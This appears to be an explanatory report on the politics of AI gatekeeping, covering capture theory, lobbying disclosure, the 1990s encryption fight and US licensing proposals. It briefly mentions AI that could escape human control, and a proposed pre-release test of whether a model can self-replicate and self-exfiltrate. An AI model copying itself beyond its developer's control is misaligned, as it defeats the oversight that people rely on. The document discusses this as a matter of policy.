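# The opposition to gatekeeping in AI politics and its effect on safety policy

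## What gatekeeping means in AI policy, and who opposes it

In AI policy, gatekeeping means control by a few companies or officials over who may build, release or use advanced AI. Examples include a company deciding who may use its strongest model and for what, or a government requiring developers to get approval first. Opponents include privacy activists, open-source programmers, builders of decentralized networks, populists of the left and right, and companies that earn money from freely available models. They have no common organization and fight each other on many other questions, so "anti-gatekeeping coalition" is only an analyst's label for whichever of them take the same side in a given dispute. Supporters of gatekeeping think that some AI systems could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control, and that somebody must therefore be able to refuse permission.

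### The basic terms

An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Whoever holds the file can run the model. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, is an open-weight model: anyone with enough hardware can download it, alter it and run it. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, because the company keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers only send queries. A developer can monitor a closed model's users and cut them off, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. ("Open source" strictly asks for more than open weights, including the code, though politicians tend to use the terms interchangeably.)

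Laws about frontier models, the most capable of their time, usually define which models they cover with a compute threshold, a cut-off in the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, while the European Union's is 10^25. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens (word fragments) and then by six. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below California's. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites an expert who described industry attempts to raise the European threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

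Licensing means that a developer needs official approval before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug maker needs approval before it sells a new medicine. It is stricter than a disclosure rule, which requires a company to publish its safety plans but lets it proceed without approval. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier models, for example, California could no longer enforce a safety statute that covered them. A broad preemption law would override much more than safety rules. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, almost 150 of which became law, on subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI.

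### Three fears that share a word

Some opponents of gatekeeping worry that regulation will protect large AI companies from competition. A rule that costs every developer the same amount is a heavier burden on a small firm, so a large firm may gain an advantage even though it pays too. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI incumbents have good reason to want such protection. Leadership at the frontier has shifted among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023. Those figures also suggest that no company controls the market yet. The cost of frontier training already keeps most newcomers out, whatever the law requires. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars.

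Users worry instead about losing control of tools they depend on. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example from summer 2026. Anthropic had a policy that could silently degrade a product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers protested, and the company reversed course. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make it.

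The largest fear is that whoever controls AI will end up ruling everyone else. In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that market power can become the power to set rules. Once banks, hospitals and public offices run on a few companies' models, those companies' choices about access and design work somewhat like regulation. Fortunato is concerned with private firms, but libertarians who share his fear usually worry about the government, so a licensing agency looks to them like part of the danger.

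The three fears call for different remedies. Exempting start-ups from licensing helps new firms but does nothing for the customer of a closed model. Open weights free that customer, but the largest owner of data centers still has the largest share of the world's AI. A strong regulator might check the companies, but officials would then be the gatekeepers. It is therefore hard to predict which bill a person will support just from their opposition to gatekeeping.

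### The currents and the companies

The cypherpunks were a 1990s movement that sought privacy and freedom through freely available encryption software. Their successors in AI believe that publishing code protects liberty better than petitioning for it, and they want models that run privately on people's own machines. Decentralists want networks that spread the training or running of AI over many owners' computers, so that no single party can switch it off. Many such networks pay participants in crypto tokens, which gives their builders a financial motive in addition to their ideological one.

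Open-source developers want the right to publish, study and modify models, though some accept limits. Konwinski grants that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he rejects "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money and enough computing power to work near the frontier. He argues that having more researchers improves safety because they find more mistakes, as happened in medicine and aviation. But regulators in both fields approve products before the public uses them, which weakens the comparison.

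The left anti-monopoly current wants more regulation of the industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls AI "a fight about power, not progress" and recommends worker organizing, a "zero-trust" policy agenda and local campaigns over data centers. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes an explicitly anti-capitalist approach with democratic control of technological infrastructure. These groups and the open-source developers seem unlikely to agree for long, because Konwinski's commons needs frontier-scale computing and AI Now cites with approval an Indiana group that has called for a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers.

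On the right, anti-elite critics distrust Silicon Valley's owners and often the experts who would staff a regulator. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, is their best-known voice. They want to curb the companies without building up federal agencies, which is difficult. Fortunato points out in Social Europe that populist leaders and dominant platforms both treat regulators and courts as obstacles, so attacking those institutions can give the companies more freedom. Left and right agree on some local questions. AI Now notes that free-market and progressive groups have both criticized tax breaks for data centers.

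Some businesses also oppose gatekeeping. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models, the French developer Mistral became known for its open releases, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that build on such models. They want fewer legal duties on what they sell or fund. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would donate to candidates who opposed what it called "misguided regulatory policy". One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues reported that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. These companies bring the coalition most of its money, but they are also the members least reliably committed to openness, because a firm can close its next model when openness stops being profitable.

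### Regulatory capture, and bootleggers and Baptists

Nearly everyone in these disputes accuses someone of regulatory capture, in which firms steer the rules or regulators that govern them for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the idea in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his claim that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The typical case is an established firm that welcomes a licensing requirement because it keeps competitors out.

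Later scholars widened the term to cover firms that weaken or block rules, so it now has two conflicting meanings. R Street uses "capture" for safety laws that shelter incumbents. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, mostly use it for companies and governments that together hold off regulation. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, often alongside the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The count shows which tactics reporters describe but, as Birhane and colleagues say, does not measure how often capture succeeds.

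Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in early 2024. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, but most did not think that industry had already captured US policy. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews. The sample was small and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. One expert also doubted that companies were using policy to affect competition because developers had not yet commercialized their products, which is no longer true. The interviews still offer some evidence against the view that every safety bill serves to protect established companies from competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but it also concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors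 out.

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 essay by the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, gives a subtler account of how safety rules might serve incumbents. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle had expected industry to hate costly regulations but found that some companies were afraid of losing them. The explanation took its name from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. Regulators were content because the law was easy to administer. No one has to conspire or lie for this to happen, and the Baptists can be sincere.

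*AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists model to Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, who asked the Senate for AI regulation in May 2023. R Street also casts safety advocates as the Baptists, while granting that many are "undoubtedly sincere". But the model applies equally well to deregulation. A programmer who defends open weights on principle may be allied with an investor who would profit from them. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by another economist with government experience, calls the pattern universal and finds that the winning moral arguments vary greatly from one administration to the next.

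### Telling capture from sincere concern

Wei and colleagues avoid guessing at motives. They call a policy outcome capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence produced it. Neither a bad law that no company sought nor a good law that companies wanted would count. But the public interest is hard to define, since their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

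One of the more useful kinds of evidence is whether a company asks for the same thing in private as in public. Wei and colleagues report that many firms that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private, and according to a forum post titled *reverse regulatory capture*, OpenAI lobbied the EU to keep GPT out of its "high risk" category. This is evidence against the firms' sincerity, but also against Stigler's account, because a firm that wanted a rule as a barrier to rivals would push harder for it in private.

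The text of a bill is better evidence of gatekeeping than speeches about it. Duties protect incumbents from competition more when they apply to every developer, or match what incumbents already do, than when they bind only the largest developers. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to pay to catch up. It also helps to check whether someone's views changed when their interests did. Two of the experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry, who later took a stake in Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company.

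Support for a rule from people with nothing to gain is a sign of real concern, but it cannot rule out that other supporters stand to profit. Checking for that means asking whether a rule that helped incumbents less would have provided the same safety. People who allege regulatory capture deserve the same scrutiny. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these charges from corporate figures, and Andreessen Horowitz is among their examples.

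### How to read the records

Public filings supply much of the evidence about who spent what. In California, companies that employ lobbyists report every quarter on Form 635. The *Lobbying Manual* (2019) of the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that oversees these reports, includes a sample form in which an invented trade association lists five bills and one regulation, followed by a single total of $116,556.96. The form doesn't divide that sum among the six items or show whether the association supported or opposed them. So when a company lists an AI bill beside a dozen others, the total is the most it could have spent on that bill, and the true amount may be far lower. The list also leaves out bills that the company only monitored.

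Federal lobbying reports name bills and must describe the specific issue, but they give only one spending figure for the quarter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) describes this figure as a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. A person counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the time they spend on a client over three months, so a chief executive who travels to meet a senator may go unnamed, although the total should include the cost of the trip. Under the standard method, a company leaves out the cost of advertisements that urge citizens to call their representatives. Companies may instead use tax-law definitions, which include state and grassroots lobbying, so two companies' totals may measure different things. California's rules do count payments for urging others to contact officials, according to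 the California Fair Political Practices Commission's *Other Payments to Influence Fact Sheet*. Adding a company's federal total to the income its outside lobbying firms report counts the same money twice.

The figures in lobbying reports are fairly reliable. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, estimates that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of quarterly reports. It also estimates that 22 percent of reports may have failed to properly disclose lobbyists' past government jobs, which can make it harder to trace people who move between Congress and AI companies. The law does not require GAO to check whether the reports cover all lobbying.

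The Federal Election Commission (FEC) keeps separate records of election spending. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. The FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* defines the spending it reports as payments for messages that expressly urge a candidate's election or defeat, made without coordinating with the campaign. Political committees itemize such payments above $200, and FEC rules require them to report large ones within 48 hours, or 24 hours close to an election. These reports link a sum to a candidate but do not give the reason for the spending. A super PAC with AI money may attack a candidate over taxes or immigration and never mention AI. The reports also do not always reveal the original donor. Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) criticizes FEC decisions that, in its view, let wealthy interests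 hide behind "straw" donors and let super PACs buy some candidate ads without prompt disclosure.

The usual source for positions on a bill is the list of supporters and opponents that California's legislative committees attach to their analyses. Each list gives a union with 100,000 members the same single line as a group with a website and two staff, and it does not name the group's funders. It also covers only one draft of the bill on one date, so an organization that opposed the bill in April may have dropped its objections after amendments by August, while people still cite the April list.

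## The encryption fight of the 1990s

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. It was mostly the work of governments and armies until the 1970s, when academic mathematicians began publishing strong methods, which businesses wanted for computer networks. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so anyone who sent it abroad needed a license, and in 1993 it proposed a telephone chip that would let police listen in. By 2000 it had dropped the chip and relaxed most of the export rules. Much of today's argument against AI licensing, along with some of the organizations that make it, comes from that fight.

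### The cypherpunks and PGP

Eric Hughes founded the cypherpunks with John Gilmore and Tim May, according to Elon University's archive of early internet predictions. The group consisted of meetings and a busy mailing list of several hundred students, programmers and libertarians, with no charter. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, dated 9 March 1993, Hughes defined privacy as the power to reveal oneself selectively. Cash gives people that power, because a shopkeeper need not learn a customer's name, but most electronic systems identify their users by default. Hughes expected no help from governments or corporations, because both benefit from sharing what they know about people. He also did not want laws to stop them from sharing it, because he ranked free speech above privacy.

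The cypherpunks planned to build tools that reveal as little as possible about their users, such as encryption, anonymous mail and electronic money (which cryptocurrency developers later took up). They would write the software and distribute it free worldwide. Eric Hughes was confident that "software can't be destroyed" and that national laws against cryptography would have no force beyond a country's borders.

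In 1991, the software engineer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting and signing messages. That June, someone posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. Federal prosecutors investigated whether the posting was an illegal export, which carried a maximum sentence of 51 months, Arthur reported in The Independent. Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His lawyer said Zimmermann gave copies to friends as "a political statement", according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

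The prosecutors closed the case against Zimmermann on 11 January 1996 without giving a reason. One of them, William Keane, cautioned people against "concluding the Internet is now free for export", a remark that McCullagh (1996) relayed to the mailing list. The writer Simson Garfinkel thought the government wanted to avoid a public relations nightmare while keeping everyone scared, according to *AP story on PGP* (1996), a news report an anonymous user copied to the same list. No court had ruled on whether posting a file counts as exporting it. People all over the world already had PGP, and punishing Zimmermann would not have taken it away from them.

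### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. The chip offered the public strong encryption, but the government would hold a spare key, an arrangement called key escrow. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, later described the design in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. Each chip had its own permanent "unit key", and two government agencies each kept half of a copy. For each call, the two chips agreed on a temporary session key to encrypt the conversation. Before the chips would communicate, they exchanged a Law Enforcement Access Field, a block of data containing the session key encrypted under the unit key. Police with a warrant could record the call, obtain both halves of the unit key, recover the session key and listen.

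The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret, so outsiders had to trust the agency's assurance that it was secure. Cypherpunks objected that the government would hold keys that could decrypt private conversations. They and civil-liberties groups also feared that a voluntary chip would lead to a ban on other encryption. Technology companies doubted that foreign customers would buy a phone that the US government could tap.

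*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that users could get around the escrow system. The receiving chip checked the access field against a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random fields until one passed, then make a call with Skipjack's full protection and a field that was useless to police. The discovery made the front page of the New York Times, though the cypherpunk Metzger (1994) admitted that he was not sure how practical it was. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who supported Clipper and had helped the government evaluate it, said in the Times report (*NYT article*, 1994) that the flaw did not undermine the plan. NIST (1994), the standards agency that had worked on the chip with the NSA, replied that the basic design goal was met and that nobody had to use the product.

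They had a point, because a criminal who wanted to avoid police could use PGP. But that was also a good argument against Clipper, which could only help police catch people who chose to use it. Few did, and the administration gave up after several years of proposing milder forms of escrow.

### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle, and he asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department said he needed one for both his academic paper and his source code, the human-readable form of a program, though it later exempted the paper. Courts almost never reviewed export decisions, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) noted, and about the only way to get before a judge was to claim a violation of constitutional rights. Bernstein claimed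 that the license requirement violated his freedom of speech.

Bernstein won in the trial court, and two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with him in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that code also operates a computer. The judges answered that code can do this and still be expression. Computers would soon respond to spoken commands too, they reasoned, and speech would not lose its protection for that reason.

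A requirement to get a license before publishing is a "prior restraint", which US courts presume to be unconstitutional. Such a scheme can survive if officials must decide quickly and courts can promptly review a refusal. The encryption rules had neither safeguard. A 90-day limit on decisions lapsed if officials referred the case to the President, and no judge could review the outcome. Officials could also refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The rules let people export source code printed on paper but required a license for the same text on a floppy disk.

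The Ninth Circuit stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it left open the status of object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought source code was mainly a tool, because most people who obtain encryption code want to use it to protect their messages and have no interest in reading it.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision for a rehearing before a larger panel, and the government let Bernstein publish before that panel could rule (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, though other courts have followed its reasoning. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later the Second Circuit applied the same principle to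 a program that unlocked DVDs but still upheld an order against distributing it, so the government can sometimes restrict code even where it counts as speech.

### Who allied, and what worked

The organizations that filed briefs supporting Bernstein included the American Civil Liberties Union, Human Rights Watch, the conservative Free Congress Foundation, the National Association of Manufacturers and RSA Data Security, which sold encryption. Their motives differed, but ending the license requirement would have satisfied them all, whereas no single remedy would satisfy all opponents of AI gatekeeping.

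The government gave way soon after the 1999 ruling. In January 2000 it began letting people publish encryption source code online if they notified it, and letting companies export most commercial products after a single review. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, notes that many people thought the "Crypto Wars" had been won. In *Doomed to Repeat History?*, Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) present the fight as a lesson for later campaigns, and Kehl told InsideSources that an alliance of activists, technologists, business leaders and politicians of both parties had set an example. Their institute was fighting new limits on encryption at the time, so it had reason to credit the alliance.

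It is difficult to say which tactic mattered most. Free distribution had put PGP beyond the government's control before any law changed, and Blaze's experiment made Clipper harder to defend. The lawsuit threatened the whole licensing system, but exporters had complained for years about losing sales to foreign competitors, and the administration might have yielded to them anyway. The victory did not produce the privacy that Hughes wanted, because free encryption software protected messages but did not stop companies from collecting other data. Signal (2024), which runs an encrypted messaging app, published a speech describing today's mass surveillance as unimaginable in the 1990s.

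### What carries over to AI

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) joined a brief supporting Bernstein in the 1990s. CDT (2024) later advised the Commerce Department that the First Amendment may limit the department's rules for open models. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* connects the encryption fight to AI more directly, arguing that code is an integral part of AI models.

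The analogy between encryption software and open-weight models holds up well on practical points. Nobody could recall PGP once it was published, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A January 2025 export rule, which the Trump administration later dropped, covered the weights of certain closed models but exempted published ones, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Like the earlier exemption for printed code, this one left the form of distribution that was hardest to police unregulated.

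Controls on AI can also burden lawful users. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its two most capable models. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. The next day, Lawfare reports, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download. Z.ai must have trained it well before the order, so the release was hardly a response. Still, it gave foreign customers who had lost Anthropic's models an alternative, though not necessarily an equally good one.

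### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein uses Bernstein's own case to argue that weights are not protected. The judges protected source code because programmers read it to learn each other's ideas. Weights are billions of numbers, and even an expert has to run the model, or analyze it with other software, to find out what it does. Their main use is to make a machine act, and the fact that people can learn something from them is not enough to make them speech. In an example Rozenshtein borrows from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, but handing someone a padlock is still not speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also classify sharing weights as conduct. Rozenshtein allows that a ban could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, although most people use hosted models and never need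 the file.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that the weights of a language model are data, and that separate algorithms carry out the actions. The data represent a body of human writing that developers selected and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated curating other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms help. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC, so the choice of training data conveys a point of view. Paradis does not think it matters that people can't read the raw numbers, since they can't read the marks on a CD without a player either. On this view, limits on the size or release of language models would face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly drawn rule.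 Paradis thinks the government would have more freedom to regulate dangerous uses.

The CD comparison is doubtful. A CD plays back what somebody recorded, whereas a model can produce endless text that nobody chose, including text that contradicts itself. But Rozenshtein may draw too sharp a line between reading and running. The Ninth Circuit also valued source code because other scientists could compile and test it, and researchers study weights in a similar way. Hugging Face (2024), the main platform for sharing models, argues that few outsiders could do such research without released weights, because training a model costs so much.

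The courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights. The nearest case, discussed in Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), concerns a chatbot's answers rather than its weights, and the parties settled after the judge declined to decide the question. Commentators also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes a judge for concluding, against "law and logic", that it might not, while Salib (2024) places them in less protected categories of speech. Thorlin's *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) sets out only a narrow path to federal regulation of open weights.

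Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Bernstein's case suggests that these protections might be clear criteria, a firm deadline and prompt review by a judge. The Ninth Circuit struck down licensing rules that had none of the three, so the case is weaker authority against AI licensing in general than the phrase "code is speech" implies.

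### Cost, chips and attackers

Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and one programmer could write something like PGP, but training a frontier model requires data centers full of scarce chips. A government can therefore identify the few companies able to train one and regulate them before there is any file to copy, which it could never do with encryption. Training is also too expensive for the cypherpunks' successors to build their own models, so they depend on companies that release weights. The government's advantage shrinks once a model is public, because running it takes far less hardware than training it did. Khawam therefore argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

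The dangers of encryption and AI also differ. Officials in the 1990s worried that terrorists and drug smugglers would hide their messages, which is a real harm, but encryption did not teach anyone how to make a weapon. Judge Nelson compared it to a lockbox, and one person's lockbox does not make a neighbor's easier to open. An AI model can give users abilities they lack. Just Security reports that frontier models can likely generate technical information that arms-export law restricts. The same models can help defenders, and in computer security a company may be able to repair a flaw within days of finding it, but defending against a new pathogen takes much longer.

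That difference could matter in court. The Ninth Circuit noted that the government may block a publication that would directly and immediately endanger national security, and that officials had not claimed Snuffle would do so. They might make that claim about a model that can help design a weapon. Proving immediate harm would still be hard, since someone would first have to download the model, get useful help from it and act on that help.

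## Licensing proposals and exemptions for open models, 2023–2024

In 2023, the head of OpenAI asked Congress to require licenses for advanced AI, two decades after the US government stopped requiring licenses to publish encryption code. Legislators and researchers worked out what an AI license might involve, while open-source developers, investors and academics organized against the idea. Neither the United States nor the European Union adopted AI licensing in this period. The United States introduced a reporting rule that lasted less than fifteen months, and the EU included a partial exemption for open models in its AI Act.

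### Three designs for a license

Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wanted licensing and testing requirements to apply before companies release models, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman described a new agency that would license work above some level of capability and could revoke licenses. Models would have to pass set tests before release, and outside experts would audit the results. One test could check whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", as SecurityWeek quoted him, meaning copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. Altman said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, but he gave no figure for the threshold that would exempt them.

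The law firm Pillsbury noted that Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker all supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred rules for particular uses of AI, which soon became the usual alternative to licensing. Altman's own enthusiasm had faded by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported. He may have wanted protection from competitors while OpenAI was clearly ahead, or he may have seen no point in asking a new administration for something it opposed.

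In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published an outline for a law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. The framework proposed an independent body to license "sophisticated general-purpose AI models (e.g., GPT-4)" and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by AI could sue, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, would not protect AI companies.

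The outline had no exemption for open models. That June the two senators had written to Meta demanding an explanation for the leak of its LLaMA model. Hawley, one of the Senate's best-known right-wing populists, evidently thought a federal licensing body less dangerous than unlicensed companies, so distrust of technology companies does not by itself put a politician in the anti-gatekeeping coalition.

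Groups that worried about catastrophic risk liked the plan. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* endorsed licenses for models like GPT-4 and controls on their "unintended proliferation". The same group later drafted a much more detailed bill, which *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* goes through clause by clause. The bill would have sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. Low-concern systems would have faced no restrictions, developers would have had to check medium-concern systems every month for new capabilities, and high-concern systems would have needed a permit. Officials would have judged each permit application as a whole against rubrics, giving them some of the discretion that troubled the Ninth Circuit in Bernstein's case.

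Congress passed neither plan. Blumenthal and Hawley later introduced a bill, described in MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, that would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment and penalize those that refused. Other members revived the idea of licensing in the bills of autumn 2026.

### *Frontier AI Regulation*

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest argument for licensing. Seven of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper gave three reasons to regulate models before anyone uses them for a particular purpose. Developers cannot reliably predict which dangerous abilities a model will gain in training. Nobody knows how to make a released model refuse every harmful request. And models spread quickly, so many more people can misuse a model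 than could afford to build it. Meta gave the LLaMA weights only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed that experts, companies and civil society write safety standards together, and that disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protections keep regulators informed. An authority could then fine companies that broke the standards. The paper reserved licenses for the riskiest activities and warned that they might be excessive for the models of 2023. A deployment license would require the developer to show before release that it had met the standards. A development license would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model, or the company can use it heavily internally, before release. It might require strong security and a risk assessment before training.

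They considered open release a public good in general, but advised holding back potentially dangerous models until safe deployment was "demonstrably feasible", much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the company has fixed it. The comparison is a little generous, because nothing would end the wait for a model as clearly as a patch does for a software flaw.

In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting every model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A training run of that size would have cost nearly $100 million or more at the time. But somebody could download an open model trained with slightly less compute and train it past the threshold. They therefore also suggested minimal rules for the open release of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute. By their estimates, training at a hundredth of the threshold would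 cost about $1 million, so the rules could have reached fairly small companies.

The paper also conceded that licensing could centralize power in the licensed companies, that governments could abuse it, and that industry could capture the regulator. Its remedies included competition enforcement, help with compliance costs for small developers, and "cooling-off" periods before regulators could work for the companies they had overseen. It gave each remedy about a paragraph and deferred the choice of agency and of the checks on it.

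### The case against licensing models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, gave feedback on that paper and turned his review into an essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had already said that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, and Howard's essay applied this to licensing. He argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made impossible to misuse, so a regulator that insists on safe models must keep the weights from the public and permit only a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

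The company's own staff would still have the unrestricted model, which they could modify, study internally and use to build better models, so their lead over everyone else would grow. If AI became the most powerful technology in history, the board that decided who could build it would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Howard's title refers to the Enlightenment, when, as he tells it, Western societies rejected the idea that safety required leaving education and power to a small elite.

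Howard also doubted that licensing would keep dangerous people from obtaining powerful models. GPT-4 may have cost about $100 million to train, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford, and a thief could bribe or blackmail an employee for a copy. He argued that volunteers might train a large model over the internet, since gamers' computers together held more processing power than the AI industry did, and that preventing this would mean monitoring personal computers. Frontier training has since become more expensive, which weakens his point about cost but not his point about theft.

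Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI models but not their development, arguing that a model cannot hurt anyone until someone runs it. Under his proposal, people who misused AI would be liable for the harm. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and, in some cases, pass a safety audit first. Governments would also secure equipment that an attacker would need, such as benchtop DNA printers. He praised the EU's planned rules for high-risk applications.

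Liability works well against a bank whose model discriminates against borrowers, because the bank can be found and can pay damages. It works far less well against someone who releases a pathogen, who may be anonymous, unable to pay or dead. Howard answered that most people are not malicious, and that with open models many more of them could work on defenses. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, which Anderljung and colleagues listed among their own uncertainties. Howard also thought there was plenty of time to find out. He cited an estimate, which now looks too low, that transformative AI had less than a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043.

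Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, worried that if a few companies supplied everyone's models, one security flaw would affect all their customers, and one company's opinions could sway many users. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* adds that lobbying for a license could itself count as regulatory capture, because licensed companies could then dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. The essay grants that open models have risks of their own and need guardrails.

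Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, called the fear of AI a moral panic in "Why AI Will Save the World", which the firm published in June 2023. He sorted supporters of regulation into Bruce Yandle's "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from it. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* outlines his plan, in which large companies and start-ups build AI as aggressively as they can, without government interference, and open-source AI spreads freely. He opposed letting large companies form a "government-protect cartel" based on what he considered false claims about risk. He wanted governments and companies to address real risks together and keep the West ahead of China.

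Howard and Andreessen both opposed licensing, but Howard feared the power of large AI companies, while Andreessen objected to that power only when the government protected it. Andreessen's plan would allow a company to dominate AI through its data centers alone. a16z later cited the bootleggers-and-Baptists argument as a reason for building its political program.

The broadest protest came from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, at the end of October 2023, just before governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. Its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* collected 1,821 signatures. The statement acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but argued that they can abuse proprietary ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It called the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent society-wide harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

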